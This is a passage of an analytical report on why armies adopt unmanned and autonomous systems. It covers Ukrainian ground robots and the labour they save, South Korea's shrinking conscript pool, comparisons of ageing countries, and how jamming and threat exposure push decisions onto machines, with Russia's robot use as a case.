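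In a November 2026 test, a Ukrainian National Guard company scanned a route with a laser, built a three-dimensional map from the scan, and let software drive a robot along the route for almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. Such software could in principle have done most of the driving in the 12-hour evacuation near Pokrovsk.

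The crew still watched for mines and Russian drones while the software drove. This may have made the robot more likely to survive, but it didn't reduce the number of people needed to operate it. Someone also has to scan the route first, and a fresh crater or a fallen tree can make the map wrong. The saving in labour would be large if one crew could supervise several robots on mapped routes, as one pilot already does with five bomber drones, but a single run with one robot is still far from that.

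Reports of autonomy in attacks can be ambiguous. 24 Kanal describes a tactic in which heavy drones drop explosive robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then advance "autonomously" to their targets. But the same article lists elements of AI among the things that ground robots urgently need to resist jamming, so "autonomously" may mean only that no soldiers go with them.

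Terminal guidance is the most familiar form of autonomy in the air. It is cheap enough for routine use, but the share of Ukraine's FPV drones that have it is uncertain.

Terminal guidance can ease a shortage of drone pilots by helping each crew hit more targets, though it does not reduce the size of the crew. If, for example, guidance raises the hit rate from one drone in four to one in two, the same crew destroys twice as many targets in a shift, and the army needs half as many crews for the same result. The benefit depends on how much accuracy improves, and the improvement will be greatest where jamming cuts the video link just before impact.

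### Labour saved or deaths avoided

RAND expects support work to remain the robots' most important role for the foreseeable future. Infantry can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks get stuck, and an assault depends on a control link that the enemy is trying to break. These problems affect supply and evacuation less, and a small robot is harder to spot than a truck. An operator survives when a robot is destroyed, but RAND says the robots still need people to steer them, so they do not drastically reduce the number of personnel an army needs.

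Whether a supply robot saves labour depends on what it replaces. Russian drones have made trucks unusable near the front, so a robot there often replaces soldiers on foot. If each soldier carries 25 kilograms, it takes ten of them to move what one robot carries. Where trucks can still operate, robots waste labour, because one driver with a truck could carry several times a robot's load.

By a rough calculation, supply robots saved Ukraine the labor of about 5,800 people in October, before subtracting mechanics and other support crew. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said that one robot in his unit made 18 supply runs in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or about five hours a run. If every mission in October had taken that long, the robots would have been moving for about 154,000 hours. If each operator drove for 240 hours a month, about 640 people could have done all the driving.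 Moving the same loads on foot, with ten porters per load walking for the same number of hours, would have taken about 6,400. The saving is about 2% of the some 300,000 recruits that Ukraine needed to refill its brigades, according to a 2025 OSW estimate cited by RFE/RL. Even if the calculation is too low by a factor of five, supply robots would fill only a tenth of the gap.

Larger reductions in the need for soldiers would have to come from replacing the infantry who hold the line. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, expects that units that actively use robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. Suppose a unit needs 100 soldiers on the line and has 25, which is consistent with the soldiers' accounts. A 30% cut would lower the requirement to 70 and the shortfall from 75 to 45. The unit would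 still have little more than a third of the soldiers it needs, and it would also have to find people to run the robots.

Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told CEPA that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year, three to four times the target for 2026. At $30,000 each, they would cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion a year. Trybushna has a commercial motive to overstate the need, but her estimate implies that present production is far too low to replace the infantry.

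Using 150,000 robots a year would also require many operators. The figure is yearly because the enemy keeps destroying robots. If each lasted a month, 12,500 would be in service at any time, and with four people to each robot, as in the invented example earlier, they would need 50,000 people. An army might still be better off, since those 50,000 would be safer than the infantry they replaced and could work longer before exhaustion or injury, but they would need training first.

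Training soldiers to use robots is already a bottleneck. It can take a few months, and many brigades cannot spare soldiers from the front for that long, according to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026). Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, said that robots can cover around 90% of logistics if a unit has the resources, people and organisation, but that units often lack the people. Many of those who work on robots began with an interest in electronics, and a commander cannot assign just anyone who is free. Shmyryov counts about 550 robot models, many with their own parts and connectors, which makes training and repair harder.

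Soldiers who use robots in combat are enthusiastic about them but do not expect robots to replace them. Obi, of the 3rd Special Operations Regiment, thinks a robot with a machine gun is often more intimidating than an infantryman. Dmytro, of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, told CEPA that the enemy will move in wherever there is no Ukrainian infantry. When small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers still have to clear the buildings and stay there. According to the Atlantic Council, former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi says robots already make it possible to take people off the front line and reduce casualties, but cannot yet replace soldiers at scale.

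Official claims about lives saved are too high. The Defence Ministry said in April 2026 that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times by going into the most dangerous areas instead of soldiers. There were 24,543 missions in the first quarter of the year, so the ministry seems to have counted about one life per mission. The unit NC13 advertises 6,000 lives saved, but Zinkevych told Tucha that this is the number of people robots replaced in strike missions. If one in ten of those people would have died, the robots saved 600 lives, which would still be an excellent result for a single unit.

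Fewer deaths might also ease the shortage by making soldiers less likely to desert. A soldier called Yaroslav, who had served with 40 to 50 men in one brigade in the summer of 2023, told the Kyiv Independent that about half were killed and that he was among the last survivors to leave without permission. He thought the army would have had enough people if commanders had valued them. OSW reports that sending recruits to assault units on the worst parts of the front makes mobilisation harder. Using machines for more of the dangerous work could therefore reduce losses to desertion as well as to Russian fire, but nobody has shown that this is happening. Robots also would not fix the overcrowded training camps from which many recruits run away.

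### Did the shortage cause the adoption?

The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade makes heavy use of ground robots despite being well staffed, which suggests that a shortage of soldiers is not the main reason for using them. OSW names it among the reputable units that attract volunteers and have over 90% of their authorised strength. The brigade held the intersection with one robot, has a separate unit for robotic supply and evacuation, and was among the top three users of ground robots on the ministry's list for April 2026. First on that list was a medical battalion, which rescues the wounded under fire.

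A well-staffed brigade can spare soldiers for training and workshops, and its reputation probably attracts engineers and donations. A severe shortage may therefore delay adoption within a single unit, as Halenko's account suggests. But one brigade's experience does not show how a shortage affects the whole country. A government short of soldiers may order robots for all its units, and those best able to use them will adopt them first.

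The timing suggests that danger did more than the manpower shortage to speed the adoption of ground robots. Ukraine was already struggling to find recruits in 2023, but its ground robots were making only dozens of trips a month until fairly recently. Their use grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, as Russian FPV drones, many of them guided by fibre-optic cable, spread so far behind the front that trucks could no longer reach it. Part of the delay was due to development time, since Ukrainian companies had to design the robots and increase their output, which rose by 488% in 2025 alone. But Ukraine first used the robots to carry supplies along exposed roads that had become deadly, rather than to do the safer jobs behind the lines that also occupy large numbers of people.

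## Demographic decline in South Korea and other ageing countries

Demographic decline should speed the adoption of autonomous military systems even in peacetime, because a country with few births can foresee a shortage of soldiers almost twenty years ahead. That is long enough to develop machines and reorganise the army around them, whereas Ukraine had to find substitutes for missing soldiers within months. The best evidence that ageing leads to automation comes from factories, because there are far more of them to study than armies.

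### Ageing and robots in factories

Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 60 countries using data on industrial robots from 1993 to 2014. They measure ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation between countries in how many robots they added per thousand industrial workers. A country where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere typically added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, a large effect given that the average country added about three between 1993 and 2014.

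The correlation could have another cause. For example, automation might change a country's age structure, because workers move to places with good jobs. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later automation could not have affected, and used only the predicted part. The estimate hardly changed. They also compared each country with itself before and after 2005, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a strong engineering tradition. The results were similar but less precise.

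Ageing leads countries to import more automatic machinery, but not more computers or manual machine tools. Firms also seem to plan ahead. Expected ageing between 2015 and 2025 had as much effect on robot adoption as ageing between 1990 and 2015, while ageing before 1990 had none. An industrial robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has reason to think about the workers it will be able to hire a decade later.

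South Korea could distort these results because it aged faster and added more robots than any other country in the data. The relationship holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo limit the influence of such outliers, although some estimates are smaller. Japan is missing from the main comparison because the definition of a robot in its statistics changed in 2000.

The more recent *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the result to AI with surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. It used a language model to classify the firms' descriptions of their own innovations, and found that 1,656 firms (1.9%) had adopted AI, automation or robotics in their production. A rise of 10 percentage points in the old-age dependency ratio (people over 64 relative to people of working age) is associated with a rise of 0.6 points in the share of adopters, about a third of the average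 share. The association is clearest in large firms, in manufacturing and in developing countries. The estimates are too imprecise to be of much use for rich countries, which include most ageing states with advanced armies.

Ageing may also eventually limit automation. *How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation* (Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos, 2026) uses an economic model of five countries and finds that ageing at first increases the number of robots, but that the shrinking number of people with high incomes later holds back further growth. Although this result is simulated rather than observed, defence ministries face a similar problem, because the smaller cohorts that supply fewer conscripts will later include fewer taxpayers to pay for the machines.

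### What carries over to armies

Armies should have at least as much incentive to plan ahead as firms do, because many weapons stay in service far longer than factory robots.

But armies run short of different people than factories do. Factories have trouble when workers under 56 become scarce relative to older ones, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find no effect of population size once they account for age structure. *Population Growth and Automation Density* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2021), which also covers 60 countries, links automation to slow population growth instead. For a conscript army, the absolute number of young men matters more than the age ratio, because nearly all its recruits are men of about 20 and the enemy's army does not shrink along with them.

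Conscripts' pay does not rise when conscripts become scarce, so a government has to judge the shortage from forecasts and vacancies, and it can ignore both for years.

Factory robots also work in fixed, predictable places. In the civilian data, ageing leads to more automation in industries where more tasks suit robots. If armies follow the same pattern, demographic decline should lead them to automate warehouses, repair shops and fixed border lines long before infantry combat.

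Firms and armies differ most in what happens if they don't automate. A firm loses sales when it cannot replace its missing workers, while an army in the same position gets smaller. A country that feels safe may accept a smaller army, or even welcome it because it costs less.

### How fast South Korea is running out of conscripts

South Korea feels threatened by North Korea, which has about 1.2 million soldiers on active duty (Kim, 2025, *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*). South Korea's own active force fell from about 690,000 in the early 2000s to 450,000 by July 2025. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30% between 2019 and 2025, to 230,000. The defence ministry says the force is already 50,000 troops short of the size it needs.

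Forecasts differ partly because they count different things. The table combines figures from Yi (2026), in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*, 송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다①]병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, and Stars and Stripes.

| Origin of the forecast | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, 2023 | The whole active force | 450,000 in 2033; below 400,000 in 2038 |
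| Defence ministry, reported in August 2026 | Men aged 20 | 332,000 in 2019; 257,000 in 2022; 228,000 in 2035; 120,000 in 2043 |
| Korea Herald, cited in 2026 | Men eligible for conscription each year | 100,000 in 2045 |

South Korea's supply of conscripts will barely change between 2025, when there were 230,000 men aged 20, and 2035, when there will be 228,000. It will then fall by nearly half by 2043. The 2043 figure is reliable because it matches the roughly 118,000 boys born in 2023. Fertility has since risen, from 0.75 children per woman in 2024 to 0.93 in April 2026, but the additional boys will not reach 20 until the mid-2040s.

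The institute expected the whole force to shrink to 450,000 soldiers in 2033, but it reached that size in 2025. One likely cause is weak recruitment of career soldiers, since about 21,000 of the 50,000 missing soldiers are non-commissioned officers (NCOs), who volunteer for several years. Births cannot explain the error, because the men who turned 20 in 2025 were born in 2005, before the forecast was made.

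Government policy explains much of the rest. Men served for 36 months when the Korean War ended in 1953, and they serve for 18 in the army today. A reform that began in 2018 cut service from 21 months to 18. Estimates of the number of conscripts in the army range from 220,000, which is the minister's figure, to 270,000, which is 60% of the active force. Each extra month of service would therefore add 12,000 to 15,000 soldiers, and restoring the three months would add about 37,000 to 45,000. South Korea could thus remove most of its present shortage on paper without new technology, although conscripts could not fill the NCO posts.

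### Alternatives to machines

In August 2026, Hong So-young, the head of South Korea's conscription agency, called for a "fundamental" overhaul of military service (The Korea Times, *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security*, 2026). Several possible changes would add more soldiers than any robot programme is likely to replace.

One is longer service. Yi writes that no change in its length can alter the underlying decline. That is true of the number of young men, but not of the number in uniform. If every man served, the cohort of 2025 would supply

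230,000 × 1.5 = 345,000

conscripts at a time. The much smaller cohort of 2043 would supply

120,000 × 3 = 360,000

if men served for three years, as they did in 1953. Exemptions would reduce both numbers.

President Lee Jae Myung has proposed letting men choose between 10 months as ordinary conscripts and 36 months as better-paid NCOs. If all 120,000 men conscripted each year chose the short term, only 100,000 would be serving at a time, compared with 180,000 under the present 18-month term. Keeping the number at 180,000 would require about 31% to choose the long term. Critics doubt that enough would. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network says that few people apply for short-term NCO posts even now, and that a 10-month alternative would make those posts less attractive.

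Conscripting women would have an even larger effect. About 112,000 girls were born in South Korea in 2023, so a draft of both sexes in 2043 would have about 230,000 people to choose from, as many as the men-only draft had in 2025. Israel, Norway and Sweden already conscript women. In South Korea the idea is highly contentious politically, and neither the president's proposal nor the ministry's includes it.

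The ministry prefers to hire professionals. It wants 50,000 skilled NCOs to operate advanced weapons and career soldiers to make up 63% of the active force by 2040, up from 40%. The Korea Times reports that a staff sergeant would earn around 40 million won ($27,000) a year. At that salary, 50,000 of them would cost 2 trillion won a year, or about 3% of the 2025 defence budget. The ministry can afford this but may not find enough recruits. A force of 350,000 would need about 220,000 career soldiers to reach 63%, some 40,000 more than today, and they would have to come from a shrinking population of young people.

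South Korea also plans a smaller army supported by more civilians. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Gyu-baek*, the defence minister would keep 350,000 active troops and add 150,000 civilian employees, contractors and standing reservists. Private companies would guard more rear bases, and the Coast Guard would take over coastal surveillance. This makes sense in an ageing country because older workers, who are becoming more numerous, can replace scarce young men in jobs such as guarding warehouses.

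Machines appear to have a smaller part in the plan than the announcements imply. 송 gives the total defence workforce, including civilians and standing reservists, as about 560,000 now and 500,000 in 2040. The active force would lose 100,000 people while the other groups gained 40,000. Technology therefore has to make up for a net loss of about 60,000 people, or 11%, even though the number of 20-year-old men will fall by nearly half.

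### Plans and fielded systems

South Korea has announced more unmanned systems than almost any other country at peace, but it has fielded few of the ones that would save labour.

| Programme | Aim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance of the border | Cut guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 | Goal subject to reviews at each step |
| Small drones | 110,000 by 2029 | 11,265 training drones planned for 2026 |
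| Cheap expendable drones | More than 20,000 by 2030 | Large-scale fielding due to start in 2028 |
| Army TIGER+ | Combine soldiers with AI and robots throughout the army by 2040 | Test units and exercises |
| Robots for supply, repair and medical work | Replace support troops | Studies |
| Hyundai's robots | Reconnaissance, patrols and logistics | Talks |

The border plan would save the most labour, at 16,000 guards, or about a quarter of the 60,000 people that technology has to replace. AI would look for signs of intruders and mobile troops would respond, so the army would still have soldiers to send if the sensors failed, as they did at the Gaza fence. It is unclear whether the 6,000 include those mobile troops. If not, the saving is smaller.

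A shortage of computing power is a more immediate obstacle. The Asia Business Daily reports that the military gave up a plan to buy 320 more graphics processors in 2025 because it had nowhere to put them. Security rules bar it from using private cloud companies. New data centres would have to be underground and withstand chemical attack and electromagnetic pulses. They would cost more than 2 trillion won, as much as a year's pay for the 50,000 new NCOs.

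South Korea has tried to automate its border with North Korea before. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed gun with cameras and heat sensors that could detect a person, demand a password and open fire. Reports differed on whether it could shoot without permission, and the company said that an operator would decide. The army tested the gun on the border in 2010, but there is no public evidence that wide deployment followed, and 22,000 soldiers were still on guard there in 2026. Part of the reason may be that each gun reportedly cost about $200,000, while conscripts were plentiful and earned less than $100 a month in 2010. South Korea was therefore interested in border robots well before it ran short of soldiers.

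The drone programme has less to do with demographic decline than the border plan does. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back justified it by citing North Korea's progress with unmanned systems and the effect of cheap drones on recent wars. Ahn wants soldiers to use a drone like a "second personal weapon". The 500,000 "drone warriors" are ordinary troops, who will all learn to fly one. This could make each soldier more effective, but a drone that needs its own pilot does not reduce the number of soldiers in a unit.

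The targets are also ambitious. If the military receives all 11,265 training drones this year, it will need about 33,000 more each year from 2027 to 2029 to reach 110,000. A separate goal of making the drone force about 30 times larger by 2040 cannot be checked because the ministry has published neither the force's current size nor its planned size.

Domestic politics has disrupted the programme too. A court sentenced former president Yoon Suk-yeol to 30 years in prison in June 2026 over a drone flight into North Korea, which prosecutors said was meant to justify his declaration of martial law. Lee's government abolished the drone operations command after the affair. Under the new arrangement, the individual services take over combat operations (Bahk 2026, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*).

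Army TIGER+ is further along than the other ground programmes. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) reports that the army formed an integrated unmanned combat unit in January and a squad of soldiers and robots in July. At an exercise on 14 October, drones laid smoke and unmanned vehicles went ahead of the troops to search for threats. The event featured 85 systems, some of them prototypes, and most of this is still pursuit rather than adoption. The army said the purpose was to reduce soldiers' exposure to danger and improve combat efficiency. Sending robots in first protects the soldiers behind them but does not necessarily reduce the number of soldiers needed, so casualty aversion seems to explain this programme better than a shortage of conscripts does.

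Hanwha Aerospace has displayed its Arion-SMET, a multipurpose unmanned vehicle, at a trade show in Seoul (송 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다④] 드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*). The vehicle could do the kind of supply work that Ukrainian robots do every day, but the South Korean army is still studying how to use such machines. In April 2026 its logistics command was choosing an institute to research robots for supply, maintenance and medical work, according to Hwang (2026), in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*. In August Anadolu's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor* described another study, on automated repair work and warehouses.

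South Korea's defence ministry has discussed buying robots from the carmaker Hyundai, according to buzb.uz's *Demographic Crisis and "Smart" Weapons*. The products are Spot (a four-legged robot), MobED (a small wheeled platform) and an exoskeleton that supports the wearer's shoulders. The military would first use them for reconnaissance, patrols and logistics rather than combat. The exoskeleton is not an unmanned system, but it might let an older or weaker person do a job that now needs a fit 20-year-old.

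Officials usually give more than one reason for these programmes. *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, lists solving the manpower shortage and minimising wartime casualties among the expected benefits. Many soldiers work in border surveillance, repair and warehouses, where they face little danger in peacetime, so demographic decline explains the automation of these jobs better than the aim of reducing casualties does. It also explains the timing better than the threat from North Korea, which has been severe for more than seventy years. So far, though, demographic decline has mainly produced plans and studies, perhaps because the steepest fall in conscripts is still ten years away.

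### A simulated war between the Koreas

*The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness* uses a simulation to study how South Korea should combine soldiers and unmanned systems. In each army, machines can destroy both machines and people, while human fighters can kill only people. Maintenance staff do not fight, but damaged machines cannot return to battle unless there are staff to repair them. Some of the wounded also recover. The armies fight repeated battles until one side has nothing left.

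North Korea always starts with 50 machines, 100 fighters and 30 maintenance staff. South Korea's force varies.

| South Korea's machines | Fighters | Maintenance staff | Winner | Battles until the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | South Korea | About 175 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | South Korea | About 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | North Korea | More than 175 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | South Korea | About 15 |

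Doubling the number of machines greatly shortens the war, and adding soldiers as well shortens it further. The study concludes that South Korea should combine machines with soldiers rather than replace soldiers with machines.

The third row shows why these results deserve little weight. South Korea has the same machines and fighters as the North and 20 more people to repair the machines, yet it loses. The study attributes this to the burden of sustaining more people, which is part of how the model limits the size of each group. Because adding mechanics can lead to defeat in the model, it is a poor guide to how many mechanics to hire. The machines' advantage also comes partly from the assumption that human fighters cannot harm them. The study acknowledges that its rates of loss and repair need better evidence.

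The simulation assumes, based on earlier research, that unmanned systems need many maintenance staff, but it does not measure how many. The number of South Korean machines doubles from 50 to 100 while the maintenance staff stays at 30, and none of the machines has an operator. Earlier Korean simulations that the study cites found that one unmanned system could do the work of two or three soldiers. If each machine needs one operator and 0.6 of a maintenance worker, the maintenance ratio for 50 machines, it saves 0.4 to 1.4 people, or 1.4 to 2.4 if it needs no operator.

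### Japan and Singapore compared with Italy and Spain

If demographic decline were enough to speed adoption, ageing countries should automate their armies whether or not they feel threatened. Japan, Singapore, Italy and Spain all had fertility rates of about 1.0 to 1.2 in 2024, but their security situations differ. Japan is close to China, North Korea and Russia, and Singapore is a small state that has planned for its own defence since independence. Italy and Spain belong to NATO and are far from Russia.

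Ageing is putting pressure on the civilian economies of all these countries. Digital Watch's *AI and robotics could offset impact of aging populations in Asia* reports that about 37% of Japanese people will be 65 or older by 2050. Kuncz and colleagues project that the share of Italy's population aged 19 to 64 will fall from around 60% to 50% by the same year. Singapore has responded by using many industrial robots, and New Stardom's *How Aging Populations Shaped the Rise of Robots* describes an International Monetary Fund note that groups the country with South Korea and Germany.

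Japan and Singapore, the two threatened countries, have gone further than Italy and Spain in using unmanned systems to replace scarce military personnel, and have made this more central to their defence policy. In its 2022 five-year defence plan, Japan set aside about 1 trillion yen for unmanned systems and proposed replacing the army's attack and observation helicopters with drones. Singapore's government warned years ago that its yearly intake of conscripts would be about a third smaller by 2030. The country's navy began using unmanned boats to patrol the Singapore Strait in 2025.

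Italy and Spain acquired large drones before Japan, although Japan has done more to save labour. Italy was flying Predators over Iraq in 2005, and Spain received its first Reapers around 2020, while Japan's first Global Hawk arrived only in 2022. Demographic decline is unlikely to explain any of these purchases, because large drones take many people to run. Italy bought the Predator when it was sending troops on operations abroad.

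Italy and Spain also chose an alternative to machines and now rely on smaller volunteer forces. Spain ended conscription in 2001 and Italy a few years later. An army that recruits only a small fraction of each cohort can withstand a fall in births for a long time if enough young people want to join.

A tight labour market may also explain the difference between the pairs. Japan may be turning to unmanned systems because workers are scarce, and not only because China is close. It has fewer soldiers per inhabitant than Italy, yet in fiscal 2023 it recruited only about half the people it wanted. Youth unemployment is around 4% in Japan, compared with roughly 20% in Italy and 25% in Spain, so Japanese school-leavers have many better offers than the army's. A fairer test would examine an ageing, safe country that is short of workers, and would look at supply, guard duty and patrols, where machines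 can save labour, instead of counting drones.

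## Threat exposure, with Russia as the hard case

Threat exposure fits the timing of adoption in Israel and Ukraine better than the other three conditions do. It can speed adoption in four ways: urgency loosens budgets and rules, combat quickly shows which machines work, the country needs to counter its enemy's machines, and jamming or very short warning times make remote control unworkable. Only the last is a reason to let machines make decisions. The other three could just as well produce large numbers of machines that people steer.

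Russia is the best test of how much threat exposure speeds adoption without the other conditions. It accepts heavy losses and has a much larger population than Ukraine, so neither casualty aversion nor a shortage of soldiers should push it strongly towards autonomous systems.

### Budgets, feedback and the enemy's machines

Urgency changed how Ukraine buys ground robots, but a tax rule could still delay them even in the fifth year of a war for survival. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine orders 25,000 ground robots* (2026) reports that some robots had become subject to value-added tax, which led to price revisions and delays. The Defence Ministry responded by letting contracts go ahead when prices changed, and its procurement agency signed 19 contracts worth $268 million. But the head of Tencore, which makes the TerMIT robot and would benefit from faster orders, complained in Militarnyi's *Ministry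 of Defense of Ukraine Will Procure 25,000 UGVs* that regulation still made contracting slow. His company had just given 26 robots to six units at its own expense.

In Russia, urgency gave outsiders a chance to develop military robots. According to Militär Aktuell's *Russian multi-purpose assault robots Kurier conquer the front line*, the Kurier, a tracked ground robot, began with a company from Ulan-Ude in Siberia and later won support from military bloggers and the Popular Front, a movement that President Vladimir Putin founded. Its makers showed it in early 2024, tested it near Avdiivka that April and delivered 50 in October.

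An army in combat also learns which machines to buy. Ukrainian units choose what to buy with their e-points, so their purchases reflect what worked for them. They also have a growing range of machines to choose from. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) reports that the ministry had authorised 67 new robot models since January. South Korea's army learned much less from the 85 systems at its October exercise, because nobody was trying to destroy them.

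Even an army with plenty of soldiers needs to match its enemy's machines. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces in June 2024, and Russia did the same in November 2025. Armies sometimes respond to a machine with a different one. Russia, for example, has added jet engines to some of its attack drones, which makes them harder to intercept. Ukraine now shoots down 80% of these drones, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), but its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called even the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

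### How jamming moves decisions on board

A remotely controlled drone needs two radio signals. One carries the camera picture to the operator and the other carries commands back. A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. What matters is how strong each transmission is when it reaches the receiver, and in open air strength falls with the square of distance. For the command signal, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is therefore

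J / S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone.

Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from a target that has a jammer with a hundredth of the transmitter's power. Halfway there, the drone is equally far from the operator and the jammer, so the commands are 100 times stronger than the noise. When the drone is 100 metres from the target, the operator is about 100 times further away than the jammer. That distance weakens the commands about 10,000 times more than the noise, so the noise is now about 100 times stronger than the commands. Good antennas and changes of frequency help, but the link is still weakest when the pilot most needs it. Near the ground, trees and hills can block the signal even without a jammer.

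The earlier a drone loses its link to the operator, the more its software has to decide. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and terminal guidance can handle that stretch by keeping the chosen target in the centre of the picture. If the link fails 10 kilometres out, the drone has almost seven minutes left to fly and must find its own way, often without satellite navigation, which is also easy to jam. The target may have moved by the time the drone arrives, so the software must find it again or select another, and nobody can call the drone back.

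An army can respond to jamming without adopting autonomy. A fibre-optic cable or a relay aircraft can preserve the link between a drone and its pilot, who still makes every decision. Autonomy has the clearest advantage at ranges too long for a cable, or when an army wants to fly more drones than it has pilots.

Short warning times leave fewer alternatives to autonomy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) relates human control of weapons to a loop devised by the American strategist John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. Each step takes a person time, and the time available is the distance to the threat divided by its speed. A missile that appears 10 kilometres away and approaches at 700 metres a second leaves 14 seconds. A rocket fired at a tank from 100 metres away, at 200 metres a second, leaves half a second. When time is that short, a person can decide only in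 advance, by switching the defence on and setting what it may shoot at.

Jet-powered drones are not yet fast enough on their own to force militaries to automate the decision to intercept. A propeller drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers 50 kilometres in 15 minutes, and a jet drone at twice that speed covers it in seven and a half. Even the shorter time is enough for a person to approve an interception, unless hundreds of drones arrive together.

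### How far Russia has adopted unmanned systems

Russia was a late adopter before 2022. *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a RAND study (Marcinek and Han, 2023), found that it was behind the United States, Israel and China, and that its first armed drone entered service only in late 2020. Even so, the Russian military aimed for machines to replace soldiers rather than support them. It expected this to reduce losses and dependence on manpower, and might have accepted fully autonomous systems if they became feasible.

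The war led Russia to use aerial drones on a mass scale. On one day in May 2026, Ukraine's General Staff added 2,224 Russian drones to its tally of losses, bringing the total to 269,813, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* (2026). Russian drones have also reached further behind the front. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes a growing air campaign against Ukrainian supplies in an area extending 100 to 120 kilometres behind the front.

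These drones take many people to run. Particle.news' *ISW*, an aggregator's summary, credits the institute with a figure of about 87,000 personnel for the new drone branch. In April ISW (2026) noted reports that the branch had tried to fill its recruitment quotas with university students. If those reports are correct, drones have created another personnel shortage for Russia without relieving the existing one.

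Russia's use of autonomy is harder to measure. Versions of its Lancet attack drone can lock on to a target the operator has picked, and the V2U may choose targets by itself, though analysts disagree. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of Russian drones with terminal guidance. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* includes a June 2025 report on both sides' AI drones, titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Russia's most successful answer to jamming has been the fibre-optic FPV drone, which it used widely from 2024, before Ukraine did. Each of these drones still needs a pilot, so intense jamming led Russia to use them in large numbers without delegating much to software.

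Russia started with few ground robots. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that industry and volunteers had delivered several hundred in 2024 and would deliver "many more" in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). That autumn, Ukrainian troops in the 7th Rapid Response Corps' sector destroyed an armed Kurier ground robot for the first time, according to the corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). The Lowy Institute reports that the number of Russian ground robots rose sharply during the 2025 winter and that Russia is working on models that carry and launch FPV drones.

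### Two Ukrainian counts of Russian robots

Ukraine's official counts of Russian ground robots differ. Its drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 between 1 January and 23 November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026). These hits are on video in Delta, and specialists at Brave1 checked them. Yet *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's tally for the whole war was only 3,213 on the same date.

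The General Staff began publishing its tally on 3 May, at 1,306, so the two counts can be compared from then on.

| Period | Delta | General Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 1,191 (from January) | 1,306 (from February 2022) |
| May to 23 November 2026 | 2,882 | 1,907 |

Delta's count is about 50% higher even for the months that both counts cover, so an incomplete record of the early war cannot fully explain the gap. The most plausible reason is that Delta includes disabled robots, which Russian troops may recover and lose again, while the General Staff may count only destroyed ones. Units also have a motive to log every hit. But differences in definition may not explain the whole gap, because the General Staff's count should include robots lost to mines and artillery, which would make it higher.

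Either count implies that Russia now uses far more robots than in 2024. The General Staff's figure is a little over nine robots lost a day, or about 3,400 a year, and Russia can sustain that rate only if it receives at least as many over time.

The losses also allow a rough estimate of how many missions Russian robots run. Delta recorded 466 hits in October. Ukrainian robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. If Russian robots survive about as long, 466 losses correspond to roughly 1,600 to 6,300 missions, a twentieth to a fifth of Ukraine's total for that month. The true number would be higher if many losses went unfilmed.

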